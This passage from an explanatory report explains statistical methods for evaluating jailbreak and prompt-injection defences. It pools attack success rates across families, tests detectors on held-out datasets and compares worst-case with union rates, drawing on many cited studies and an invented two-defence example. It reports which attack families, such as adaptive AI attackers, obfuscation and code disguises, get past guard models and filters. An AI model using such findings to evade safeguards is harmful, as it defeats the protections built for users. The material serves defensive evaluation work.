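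The example is also the best argument for prediction intervals. A reader who saw only the mean of 4.1% would have had no warning, and the confidence interval would have misled them further. A prediction interval with an upper end of 75% at least shows that the test could not rule out a serious failure. Evaluators should treat the interval's width as the minimum uncertainty about a new attack, and should not present its upper end as a worst case.

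The formula also relies on the log-odds following a bell curve, with most families near the middle. But A's results fall into two groups, with four families at 10% or less and two at 60% or more. Knowing which group a new attack resembles would be more useful to the company than the interval.

### Holding out whole datasets

Evaluators can test generalisation directly by testing a defence on attacks left out of its training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this for detectors of malicious prompts, using simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations while it processed a message. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% were malicious (harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets).

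Classifiers are usually trained on part of every dataset and tested on the rest, so they have always seen other prompts from the same source. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which the classifier is trained on all datasets except one and tested on that one. Fomin merged two similar datasets and ran 17 rounds, one for each dataset left out. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the AUROC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) was 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on unseen datasets, a drop of 8.4 points. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

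The average gap hides large differences between datasets. Six of them have official test sets, which allows a comparison of accuracy:

| Dataset | Accuracy, other prompts from it in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
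| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Safe-guard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small gaps between them may reflect sampling, but the large ones are hard to explain that way. Mosscap contains only attacks, so its drop in accuracy means the share of missed attacks rose from 0.5% to 20.6%.

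Some of the harmless datasets are so easy that the classifier scored 98% or more on them without training on them. These datasets show almost no gap, so they pull the average towards zero. On five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, the average gap was 12.5 points. A benchmark builder could make a detector appear to generalise better just by adding more easy harmless prompts.

The gap may arise partly because datasets have recognisable formats. If every prompt laid out as an email is harmless and every prompt in another layout is an attack, a classifier can score well by learning the layouts. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the results, so Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods for improving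 generalisation failed to close it.

The type of attack poorly predicted the result on an unseen dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the classifier detected 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Detection also depended on the language model. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, the classifier detected 98.9% with Llama 3.1 8B and 0% with the much smaller Qwen 3.5 2B.

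Six of the datasets contain only attacks. When each was held out, the detection rates with Llama ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%. If we ignore the small sampling errors in these six rates, the prediction formula gives an interval of about 2.5% to 99.9% for a seventh dataset. Real results can therefore also produce a very wide interval, like the one from Defence A's invented figures.

Holding out one dataset can be too easy a test if a similar one stays in the training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, holding out the whole category changed the result by only about one point. An evaluator who wants to predict the result on a new attack family should therefore hold out similar datasets together.

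All of these attacks were fixed in advance. The study measures how well a detector handles unfamiliar prompts. An attacker who adapts to the detector could do much better. The size of the gap also depends on which datasets the evaluator includes.

### Partial pooling and outliers

A prediction for an untested family has to rely on results from other families. Some statistical models also use those results to adjust the estimates for tested families. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends such models for AI evaluations, especially when each test is expensive and there are fewer than about 20 results per group. Its software, from the UK AI Security Institute, fits hierarchical Bayesian models. In one example, each benchmark's score comes from a distribution centred on the score for its subject area, such as coding, and each area's score comes from a distribution centred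 on the AI model's overall level.

Treating every group separately wastes information, and merging them all ignores real differences. A hierarchical model takes a position in between, called partial pooling, in which each group's estimate moves some way towards the mean of its level. With the simple random-effects model, the adjusted log-odds of family i are

yᵢ − λᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ), with λᵢ = vᵢ / (vᵢ + tau²)

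where vᵢ is the family's sampling variance. The adjustment, known as shrinkage, is large when a family has few attempts or when the families seem similar. For B's adaptive search, λ is 0.33, and the estimate drops from 40% to 34%. For A's adaptive search, λ is only 0.03, because A's families differ so much, and the estimate drops from 80% to 79%.

Shrinkage often makes estimates more accurate on average. The highest of six noisy results is likely to be high partly by luck, and pulling it down corrects for that. But this correction again assumes that the attack families are exchangeable. If adaptive search is a different kind of threat, B's 40% may be right and the shrunken estimate of 34% too low. The families that worry a security team most tend to be expensive to test, so they get few attempts and their estimates shrink the most.

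A Bayesian model also needs a prior, which is an assumption about likely values before seeing the data. In several examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that gives less than a 5% chance that tau, the spread between groups, is above 0.2. This did little harm because each benchmark had hundreds or thousands of questions. With the company's data, an approximate calculation suggests that the same prior would lower A's tau from 2.2 to about 0.6 and the estimated success rate of adaptive search from 80% to about 65%. The researchers advise checking what a prior implies before fitting the model. For attack families, a much wider prior would be appropriate.

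Another of their examples, from the AI agent test GAIA, is relevant to A's two clusters of results. On most GAIA tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A standard binomial model fits such data badly. They got a better fit from a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate and can place many of those rates near 0% and 100%. A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark as the amount of data changed.

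Pooling can also take place between individual prompts. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups prompts with similar meanings, assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, and gives each group equal weight in the average. Across four sets of attacks on two small models, this cut the error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%. The paper estimates that the usual method overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one attack set, one version of the new method changed the two models' average success rates from 31% and 21% to 26% and 24%.

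Within a group, this is complete pooling. If nine near-identical prompts never succeed and a tenth always does, the model assigns all ten a success rate of about 10%, which hides the one dangerous wording. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest that future versions allow for differences within groups.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) do not pool results across prompts. They give each prompt an independent prior, so results on other prompts cannot move a dangerous prompt's estimate towards the average. They use the separate estimates to calculate quantities such as the lowest refusal rate for any harmful prompt, with a range of uncertainty. This method requires enough repeated runs of each prompt. An evaluator who publishes partially pooled estimates should print the raw numbers of successes and attempts next to them, so that readers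 can see how far pooling moved each estimate from the raw result.

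## Explaining the differences with subgroups

Defence A's results form two clusters. Direct requests, role play, encodings and optimised suffixes rarely work, while multi-turn attacks and adaptive search usually succeed. The first four are static because they send a finished message, and the other two are interactive because they react to the model's answers. The company can measure how much of the unevenness in A's results this distinction explains. Medical researchers call this a subgroup analysis.

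### Splitting Q into parts

Cochran's Q splits exactly into a part between the groups and a part within them. The part between the groups is

Q(between) = W₁(ȳ₁ − ȳ)² + W₂(ȳ₂ − ȳ)²

where ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ are the mean log-odds of the two groups, ȳ is the overall mean, and W₁ and W₂ are the sums of the weights in each group. The part within the groups is an ordinary Q for each group, measured from that group's own mean.

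| Part of Q (invented data) | Degrees of freedom | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between static and interactive | 1 | 168.4 | 15.7 |
| Within static | 3 | 18.4 | 7.1 |
| Within interactive | 1 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Total | 5 | 191.4 | 23.9 |

The distinction between static and interactive attack families accounts for 88% of A's Q. A's common-effect rates are 4.8% for static families and 69% for interactive ones, and these two rates describe A far better than any single mean. B's rates are 18% for static families and 35% for interactive ones.

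The remaining differences within B's groups could be due to chance. A still has real differences within both groups, because its Q values exceed 7.8 on 3 degrees of freedom and 3.8 on 1, which would happen by chance less than one time in twenty. Most of A's remaining variation comes from direct requests, which succeed 1% of the time, compared with 5% to 10% for the other static families.

### Meta-regression

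Meta-regression does the same job with an equation, which also allows for differences that the grouping leaves unexplained:

yᵢ = b₀ + b₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the log-odds of family i, xᵢ is 0 for a static family and 1 for an interactive one, uᵢ is the family's difference from its group's mean, and eᵢ is sampling error. For A, b₀ is −3.14, which means a success rate of 4.2% for a static family, and b₁ is 4.02, which means the attacker's odds are about 56 times as high for an interactive one. The standard deviation of uᵢ is 0.80, compared with a tau of 2.18 without the grouping.

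The equation also narrows the prediction interval for an untested attack family. Without the grouping, A's interval ran from 0.02% to 99%. With it, the interval runs from 0.3% to 35% for a new static family and from 13% to 97% for a new interactive one. The reliability of these narrower intervals depends on how sound the grouping is.

The variable x can also be a quantity, such as the number of model calls an attack makes, and an equation can include several variables. But Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and cite a rule of thumb of ten studies for each characteristic. The company has six families, which is too few for even one characteristic by this standard.

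Some safety researchers fit a related statistical model to individual attempts. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) estimates separate effects for the model, the attack strategy, the type of input and two other features, with random effects for the prompts and the human raters. It estimates that the odds of a successful attack on Pixtral 12B are about 70 times those on GPT-4o. It lets the effect of the input type differ between models, but assumes that each attack strategy shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every model, so it could not detect a pattern like the one in the company's table, where A is better against some attacks and B against others. Detecting that pattern requires an interaction term between model and attack strategy, which lets the effect of one depend on the other. *Same Model, Different Weakness* includes an interaction term for language and attack strategy.

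### Rules from medicine

Medical researchers have long seen subgroup findings turn out to be wrong. The most common mistake is to test each subgroup separately and compare the p-values. A lowers the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 80% to 60% (p = 0.03) and that of adaptive search from 90% to 80% (p = 0.17). It divides the attacker's odds by 2.7 for multi-turn attacks and 2.3 for adaptive search, and a direct test of the difference between these effects gives p = 0.82. The separate p-values therefore don't justify reporting that A works against multi-turn attacks but not against adaptive search. Deeks and colleagues require a formal test of the difference, called an interaction test, whenever reviewers compare subgroups.

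The other danger is searching for a grouping that fits. Six families can be divided into two groups in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways. If all six had the same true rate and the 31 tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about 80% of the time. The tests overlap, so the real figure is lower. It is roughly 40% if the six results are equally precise, which is still eight times the nominal 5%.

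The problem is worse when the families really differ. For A, 26 of the 31 possible groupings pass the simple test on Q(between), including many that make no sense. The test treats all variation within groups as sampling error, so almost any division of very different families looks meaningful. Deeks and colleagues prefer a random-effects test for this reason. A plain t-test on the six log-odds also allows for scatter within groups, and only two groupings pass it: static against interactive (p = 0.008) and, narrowly, one other (p = 0.049).

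If the company chose its grouping after seeing the table, even 0.008 is weak evidence, because it is the best of 31 attempts. If the company chose beforehand, the evidence is stronger but still limited, because there are only six families. Two families picked in advance would be the two highest by chance one time in 15.

Researchers should therefore examine few subgroups, name them before seeing the results, and have a reason for each from outside the data. Even in medicine, they often break these rules. *Exploring Treatment by Covariate Interactions Using Subgroup Analysis and Meta-Regression* (Donegan, Williams and colleagues, 2015) found that 42% of the Cochrane reviews it examined had named every characteristic in advance. None explained how or why it had chosen each one, and only one planned an interaction test for every characteristic.

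Making predictions in advance is also a good test of how well researchers understand their subject. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* tested five preregistered predictions about how scaffolds (software that divides up or checks a model's work) would affect safety scores, and three were wrong. The study's largest interaction was in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A scaffold called map-reduce, which splits a task into parts, lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 but raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The average share across six models rose by only about two percentage points.

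The reason for a subgroup should also concern how well the defence works. Deeks and colleagues distinguish characteristics that predict the outcome from those that change the effect of the treatment. Smoking predicts early death, for example, but may not alter the effect of a drug. Interactive attacks succeed 80% to 90% of the time even against the undefended model, so their high success rates against A do not by themselves show that A is weak against them. The company can check this by comparing each rate with the undefended one. A divides the attacker's odds by about 17 in static families and 2.5 in interactive ones, while B divides them by about 2.5 in static families and 11 in interactive ones. The distinction therefore does change how well each defence works, with A more effective against static attacks and B against interactive ones. Measured this way, A's effect no longer varies within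 the two groups by more than chance would produce (Q is 5.8 on 4 degrees of freedom).

Even a real difference between subgroups may be caused by something other than the feature that defines them. Deeks and colleagues give the example of bone marrow transplants for leukaemia, where success might appear to depend on the age of the sibling donor. The patient's age probably matters more, and siblings tend to be close in age. The scaffolding study nearly made this mistake. Map-reduce seemed to lower safety scores by 7.3 points, but it had also removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Keeping the options recovered 40% to 89% of the loss.

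Families can be compared fairly safely within the company's own table, because they all faced the same requests and the same judge. Comparisons across published papers lack these controls, and the rankings by Nguyen and colleagues showed how much a change of judge alone can matter.

### A guard model under two attack families

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026) is the most careful study of a defence under two attack families. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards, one at a time, around the small open model Vicuna and tried to draw out 100 harmful behaviours, running each attack three times independently. One attack was a genetic search that recombined sentences from a fixed pool of 30. In the other, an AI model read the target's replies and rewrote its prompt in response.

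| Safeguard | Success, genetic search | Success, AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Voting over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Prompt that primes refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Filter for odd tokens | 74% | 24% |
| Probe of the model's middle layers | 73% | 21% |
| Probe of the model's early layers | 75% | 21% |

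Against the genetic search, the guard model was the only safeguard that helped much. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the AI attacker's attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. The guard divided the odds of a successful attack by about 92 for the genetic search and by 1.2 for the AI attacker, and the second reduction could easily be chance. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the guard, since each search against a safeguard continued from the prompts found in the undefended search.

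The genetic search also had thirty times the AI attacker's budget, so for most of the table the effect of attack family can't be separated from the effect of budget. The smaller budget could explain why the undefended rate fell by 52 points between the two columns. The priming prompt may have helped only because the second attack was weaker.

The AI attacker did better against the guard despite its smaller budget, so budget cannot explain the difference. Without a safeguard, the genetic search succeeded on 61 of the 67 attempts where the AI attacker did. With the guard in place, it succeeded on only 3 of the 58 where the AI attacker did. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the guard recognising the genetic search's stock framing sentences as a jailbreak, while the AI attacker rewrites the request itself until it reads as harmless. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the AI attacker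 might have done better with more attempts. Each family also consists of only one program, so the difference may not hold for genetic searches and AI attackers in general.

Their main question was whether different safeguards fail on the same behaviours, which they measured with the correlation φ. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard, φ under the genetic search ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Values this high can occur without shared weaknesses. As a baseline, they ran the same attack repeatedly on the undefended model, and φ between two runs averaged 0.62. Five pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, but the three estimates behind the average differed by up to 0.094, so no pair was distinguishable from the same attack run twice. After only two runs, no pair had exceeded the baseline, so a baseline also needs several runs.

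Much of the agreement arises because some behaviours are easy to draw out of the model and others are hard. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a model for the probability that behaviour i gets past safeguard d:

log-odds = α(d) + u(i)

α(d) describes the safeguard and u(i) how easy the behaviour is to obtain. Differences between behaviours accounted for 69% of the variance. When the researchers held constant how often each behaviour succeeded without a safeguard, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Under the AI attacker the same adjustment removed 48% of the association instead of 71%. A company that compares attack families should borrow both controls, by running each attack more than once and by using the same requests in every family.

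The filter for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts with an optimised suffix and none of the 100 fluent prompts from the genetic search, a difference so large that it needs little statistical analysis. Because the filter measures how unlikely a text is, researchers could have defined these subgroups before seeing the results.

### Detectors and their test data

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found similar reversals among detectors of malicious prompts. They trained several kinds of detector on the same 694 prompts and tested them on four sets. The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over three random divisions of the training data. Macro-F1 gives malicious and harmless prompts equal weight as groups. The hybrid detector combines a measure of meaning with hand-written rules about attempts to override instructions.

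| Test set | Word counts | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Injections and harmless lookalikes | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Qualifire (standard injections) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

On the third set, a method that only counts words and word pairs beat both RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are language models adapted to the task. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, scored 0.72 on Qualifire and 0.45 on the lookalikes.

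The sets differ in their harmless prompts as well as their attacks, so it would be wrong to read the rows as attack families. The third set deliberately uses harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. Testing the same attacks with each kind of harmless prompt would separate the effect of the attacks from that of the harmless prompts. Which detector does best also depends on the measure. On the third set, if a detector may block only 1% of harmless prompts, DeBERTa catches 35% of attacks and word counting catches 23%.

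Akinrele and Gowda also divided the prompts by length and complexity, and reported the leading type of detector for some of the slices. For example, DeBERTa led on short prompts with 0.71. They chose these slices and gave them descriptive names after seeing the results. The findings are worth testing on new data, but a security team should not yet use them to choose a detector.

### Who defines a family?

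Every result so far depends on how someone chose to group the attacks. *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) sorts prompt injections into ten categories and three larger groups, with 25 prompts in each category. The table gives the share of prompts that got past three increasingly strict filters around a simulated email assistant.

| Category | Wang's group | Keyword filter | With pattern checks | With intent check |
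|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | Syntactic | 36% | 24% | 24% |
| Role impersonation | Syntactic | 68% | 28% | 12% |
| Obfuscation | Syntactic | 84% | 72% | 76% |
| Instruction wrapping | Syntactic | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| Context tampering | Contextual | 52% | 36% | 32% |
| Payload splitting | Contextual | 64% | 52% | 52% |
| Emotional manipulation | Semantic/social | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| Reward framing | Semantic/social | 64% | 52% | 48% |
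| Threats | Semantic/social | 48% | 48% | 32% |
| Fictional framing | Semantic/social | 64% | 36% | 28% |

The categories respond differently to stricter filters. Role impersonation falls from second place to last, while pattern checks do not reduce the success of emotional manipulation. The three groups explain almost none of the differences between categories. Under the strictest filter, their average success rates are 32%, 42% and 38%. A chi-squared test of the ten categories gives 35.4 on 9 degrees of freedom, of which only 1.6 lies between the groups. The 32% average for syntactic attacks fits none of the four categories in that group, since obfuscation succeeds 76% of the time and the other three, which are the least successful of all ten, average 17%.

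An attack counts as a "success" here if it gets past the filter, whether or not the model would have obeyed it, so every category scores 100% with no filter. Obfuscation's 76% success rate comes from 25 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 93%. Wang also reports a 97.6% success rate for obfuscation combined with emotional manipulation, but calculated it from the separate rates plus an assumed bonus instead of testing the combination.

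Other researchers group the attacks differently. Wang puts role impersonation with the syntactic attacks and fictional framing with the social ones, whereas *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) puts both in one family. That family covered 51% of the dialogues in a contest where people tried to jailbreak models. The paper's taxonomy has seven families based on how an attack works, with automatically generated attacks as a separate dimension.

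The same attack can even fit two families in one study. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* includes role play in both the static disguises and the persuasion strategies. Persuasion is also hard to classify. It uses no feedback from the model, so it is static by the company's definition. Its results against Fable 5 fit that label, with a success rate of 0.42% compared with 5.02% for tree search. Against Fable 5.1, the rates were much closer, at 7.63% and 8.75%. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the change, but a grouping that fits one model's results may not fit its successor's.

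The company's own grouping has the same weakness. If the search program tunes the optimised suffixes against the defended model, many security researchers would call the attack adaptive. Moving that family to the interactive group lowers A's rate in that group from 69% to 52% and Q(between) from 168 to 115. The t-test's p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.13.

The drawback of splitting families more finely is that each part has fewer attempts. Yet even within a single attack, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) found that success varied substantially with settings such as the prompt template or the number of conversation rounds. The paper proposes reporting how sensitive each attack is to its settings alongside its best result.

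Fixed classification rules at least prevent researchers from redrawing attack families to suit the results. MLCommons, a standards organisation, uses written rules to sort attacks by how they work, separately from the kind of harm requested. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that role play and templates, and attacks that wrap a request in a structured format, had the highest average success rates on eight open models. Only eleven attacks contributed to the results, so a category's average may reflect the particular attacks chosen to represent it. MLCommons keeps the attacks private so that attackers cannot copy them and developers cannot train against them. As a result, only approved auditors and researchers can regroup the results and check whether the same categories still have the highest success rates.

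## Worst-case summaries and attackers who try everything

An attacker needs only one attack that works, however the company groups them. Many security researchers therefore judge a defence only by the attack that succeeds most often against it. By that standard, B, at 40%, is clearly better than A, at 80%.

The argument has four premises:

1. The attacker decides which attack family to use.
2. The attacker knows, or can find out, which family works best against the defence.
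3. The attacker has the skill, time and money to use that family.
4. A success does the same harm whichever family produced it.

If all four are true, the attacker's chance of success is the highest rate in the table, and A's excellent result on direct requests is irrelevant. In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) imagines a model with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. He counts the model as broken even though it largely resists two of them, because attackers won't pick at random from a list of mostly ineffective methods.

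The first premise holds for anyone who misuses a model on purpose. The second and third are more doubtful. Goodfellow notes that a provider may ban accounts that seem to be trying out attacks, and that an attacker in a hurry may have to commit to one method. These obstacles matter less for open models, because attackers can practise on their own copy, and less once somebody publishes a working attack, because others can then use it without much skill. The fourth premise is reasonable if the judge counts only answers that really help the attacker.

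### Worst family, worst few and union

The worst-family rate is the highest success rate among the tested families. It depends on a single row of the table, so an evaluator may prefer a tail mean, which averages the few highest rates. The two highest rates average 70% for A and 35% for B. A tail mean over one family equals the worst-family rate, and over all six it equals the family average, so choosing how many families to include again means choosing weights.

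Both numbers apply to an attacker who picks one family and uses it for every request. A more flexible attacker tries another family whenever one fails. The union rate, the share of requests on which at least one family succeeds, measures this attacker's success.

Goodfellow's simplest example has two test items and two attacks, each of which works on a different item. Each attack succeeds on 50% of the items, so the worst-family rate is 50%, but the union rate is 100%. With 100 items and 100 attacks that each break a different item, the worst-family rate would be 1% and the union rate would still be 100%.

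If testers try every attack family on the same requests, the union rate can't be lower than the worst-family rate, because it includes every request that the most successful family broke. If the families are tested on different requests, the union rate can be lower. Suppose testers run adaptive search on 50 requests and break 40, then send another 450 only as direct requests, and 1% of those succeed. The worst-family rate is 80%, but the union rate across all 500 requests is about 9%.

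To calculate a union rate, an evaluator needs to know which requests each family broke. The success rates alone only set limits. The union rate must be at least the highest family rate and at most the sum of all the family rates, or 100% if the sum is larger. For the company, assuming that each family made one attempt at every request, the limits are very wide:

| Summary (invented data) | Defence A | Defence B |
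|---|---|---|
| Worst-family rate | 80% | 40% |
| Mean of the worst two families | 70% | 35% |
| Union rate, lowest possible | 80% | 40% |
| Union rate, if families succeed independently | 94% | 83% |
| Union rate, highest possible | 100% | 100% |

If the families all break the same easy requests, B halves the flexible attacker's success. If they break unrelated requests, B's lead shrinks to 11 points. B could be worse than A if the families break different requests on B but the same ones on A. The company needs its request-level records to tell which case applies.

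### How large the gap is in practice

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* applies the same idea to different settings of one attack. Maple and colleagues propose two measures to report beside the best result:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

union coverage = requests broken under at least one setting / all requests

In the first case, an AI attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests in response to answers from the target, the open model Mistral-7B. The attacker used one of three instruction templates (role play, logical appeal or an appeal to authority) for up to three rounds.

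| Rounds | Role play | Logical appeal | Authority | Union of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 17% | 24% | 48% |
| 2 | 42% | 31% | 47% | 75% |
| 3 | 53% | 55% | 69% | 88% |

A paper that reported only the best setting would give 69% and miss 19 requests on which another template succeeded at the same depth. The mean over all nine settings is 39.7%, so the variant sensitivity is 0.425.

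Some of the gain from combining the templates may come from trying three times rather than from differences between the templates, although Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement one another. If three attempts with these success rates were independent, at least one would succeed 49%, 79% and 93% of the time, slightly more than they observed. Running the authority template three times would show how much of the gain comes from repetition. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* used repeated runs of one attack as a baseline in this way.

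Their second case was an encoding attack with 36 combinations of settings. Against Mistral-7B, the best combination succeeded on 81% of requests and the mean across combinations was 15.9%, but at least one combination worked on every request. The variant sensitivity was 0.803. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the best combination succeeded on only 17% of requests, but at least one combination worked on 43% of them.

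Variant sensitivity has the same weakness as other averages, because it depends on how many poor settings the tester includes. Fifteen of the 36 combinations never worked against Mistral-7B. Without them, the mean would be 27.3% and the variant sensitivity 0.66, but the union would still be 100%.

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared eleven separate attacks. They used the attacks to hide 100 harmful requests in encodings or pictures, which they sent to a model that accepts images. They tested several guard models alone and then with a preprocessor that transcribes pictures and restates encoded requests in plain words for the guard.

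| Defence | Mean of 11 attacks | Most successful attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% | 89% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 17% | 36% | 66% |
| LlamaGuard-3 with preprocessor | 17% | 49% | 78% |
| WildGuard | 19% | 45% | 77% |
| WildGuard with preprocessor | 11% | 46% | 68% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 18% | 61% | 84% |
| GuardReasoner-VL with preprocessor | 11% | 47% | 71% |

The preprocessor cut WildGuard's mean by about two fifths, but the union fell by only nine points because the most successful attack, which presents the request as computer code, worked as well as before. With LlamaGuard-3, the mean did not change and the union rose by 12 points. The union was 3.3 times the mean without a defence and 6.3 times the mean for WildGuard with the preprocessor, so a defence that weakens most attacks can make the mean less informative.

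In one case, the mean and the union moved in opposite directions. SemanticSmooth is a defence that rewords each message several times and takes a majority vote over the answers. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the number of rewordings, it did better against eight of the eleven attacks. The mean fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the union rose from 81% to 83%. The attacks broke six new requests and failed on four that they had broken before, so the rise could easily be chance. Still, the results show no sign that the extra rewordings helped against an attacker who tries every attack.

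### Precedents in image recognition

Researchers worked through many of these questions earlier with image classifiers. Small changes to a picture, often too slight for people to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. The usual score is the share of altered pictures that the classifier still labels correctly, so a higher score means a safer classifier.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends finding the most damaging attack for each picture and then averaging the results over all pictures. It dismisses statements that one defence is more robust against attack X and another against attack Y, which is what the company's table shows about A and B. That is fair if every attacker can use both X and Y, but too strict for a company whose users mostly send direct requests and would never run an adaptive search.

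*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares average accuracy over several types of change with accuracy when the attacker picks the worst type for each picture. Tramèr and Boneh consider the second measure more appropriate for security. One classifier, trained to resist slight noise in the pixels, labelled 71% of small photographs correctly under noise. Its accuracy averaged 40.0% over noise and rotation, but was only 8.7% when the attacker could choose between them.

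Their results also show that an attacker can reduce accuracy below the union figure by combining attacks. A classifier trained on the worst change for each picture was 65.7% accurate when the attacker could choose either noise or rotation, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker could combine a little of each.

The union became a standard test with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that counts a success on a picture if any of the four works. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports AutoAttack results for published defences. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. One classifier with a reported accuracy of 52.4% scored 79.3%, 40.0%, 32.3% and 20.4% under the four attacks separately, and 18.5% under the union. The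 79.3% equals its accuracy on unaltered pictures, so a tester who used only that attack would have found no weakness.

In that example most of the benefit came from including the right attack, and the union added only two points. Croce and Hein list separate results for 46 of the other models, and the most successful attack was always within about 2.2 points of the union. The gaps for language models are much larger. The image attacks all search for small changes to the same pixels, so they probably find the same vulnerable pictures, while a code disguise and a distorted image exploit different weaknesses. Evaluators of image classifiers could often use the worst-attack rate instead of the union, but evaluators of language models should not assume that they can.

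In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. To allow for differences in attack difficulty, they divided each classifier's accuracy under an attack by that of a classifier trained against that attack alone, and multiplied by 100. Among 16 defended classifiers, the best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. Every classifier therefore faced at least one attack against which it was no more than 3.3% as accurate as the specialised classifier. In separate training experiments, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, so a developer who tracked only the average would have seen an improvement.

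A fixed set of attacks is still not a true worst case, because developers can tune a defence to it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore invites outside testers to submit adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language-model defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced the defences had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

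### Luck in the highest rate

The worst-family rate tends to be too high, because the family with the highest observed rate often ranks first partly by chance. Suppose all six families have a true success rate of 20% and each gets 50 attempts. Each observed rate averages 20%, but the highest of the six averages about 27%. The highest rate would average about 22% with 500 attempts per family, and about 31% with 20 families and 50 attempts each.

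The highest observed rate is, on average, at least as high as the highest true rate. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives a short proof that applies here. The observed rate of the family with the highest true rate equals that true rate on average. The highest observed rate can never be below this family's observed rate, and is sometimes above it because another family scored higher by chance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves a related result for comparisons between systems. The best of several noisy scores from the same distribution will, on average, be higher than a typical score, so reporting only the best overstates the result.

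A tail mean reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the example with six equal families, the mean of the two highest rates averages about 25%. Evaluators can also use half of the data to find the worst family and the other half to measure its rate. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen family, but evaluators sometimes choose the wrong one, so on average the result underestimates the true maximum. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) states that no general unbiased estimator of the maximum exists.

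Luck can't explain the difference between the company's two defences, because the 40-point gap on adaptive search has a standard error of about 9 points and both defences have the same worst attack family. The bias matters more when the rates are close together, as B's are, or when testers try dozens of small variations and report the highest result.

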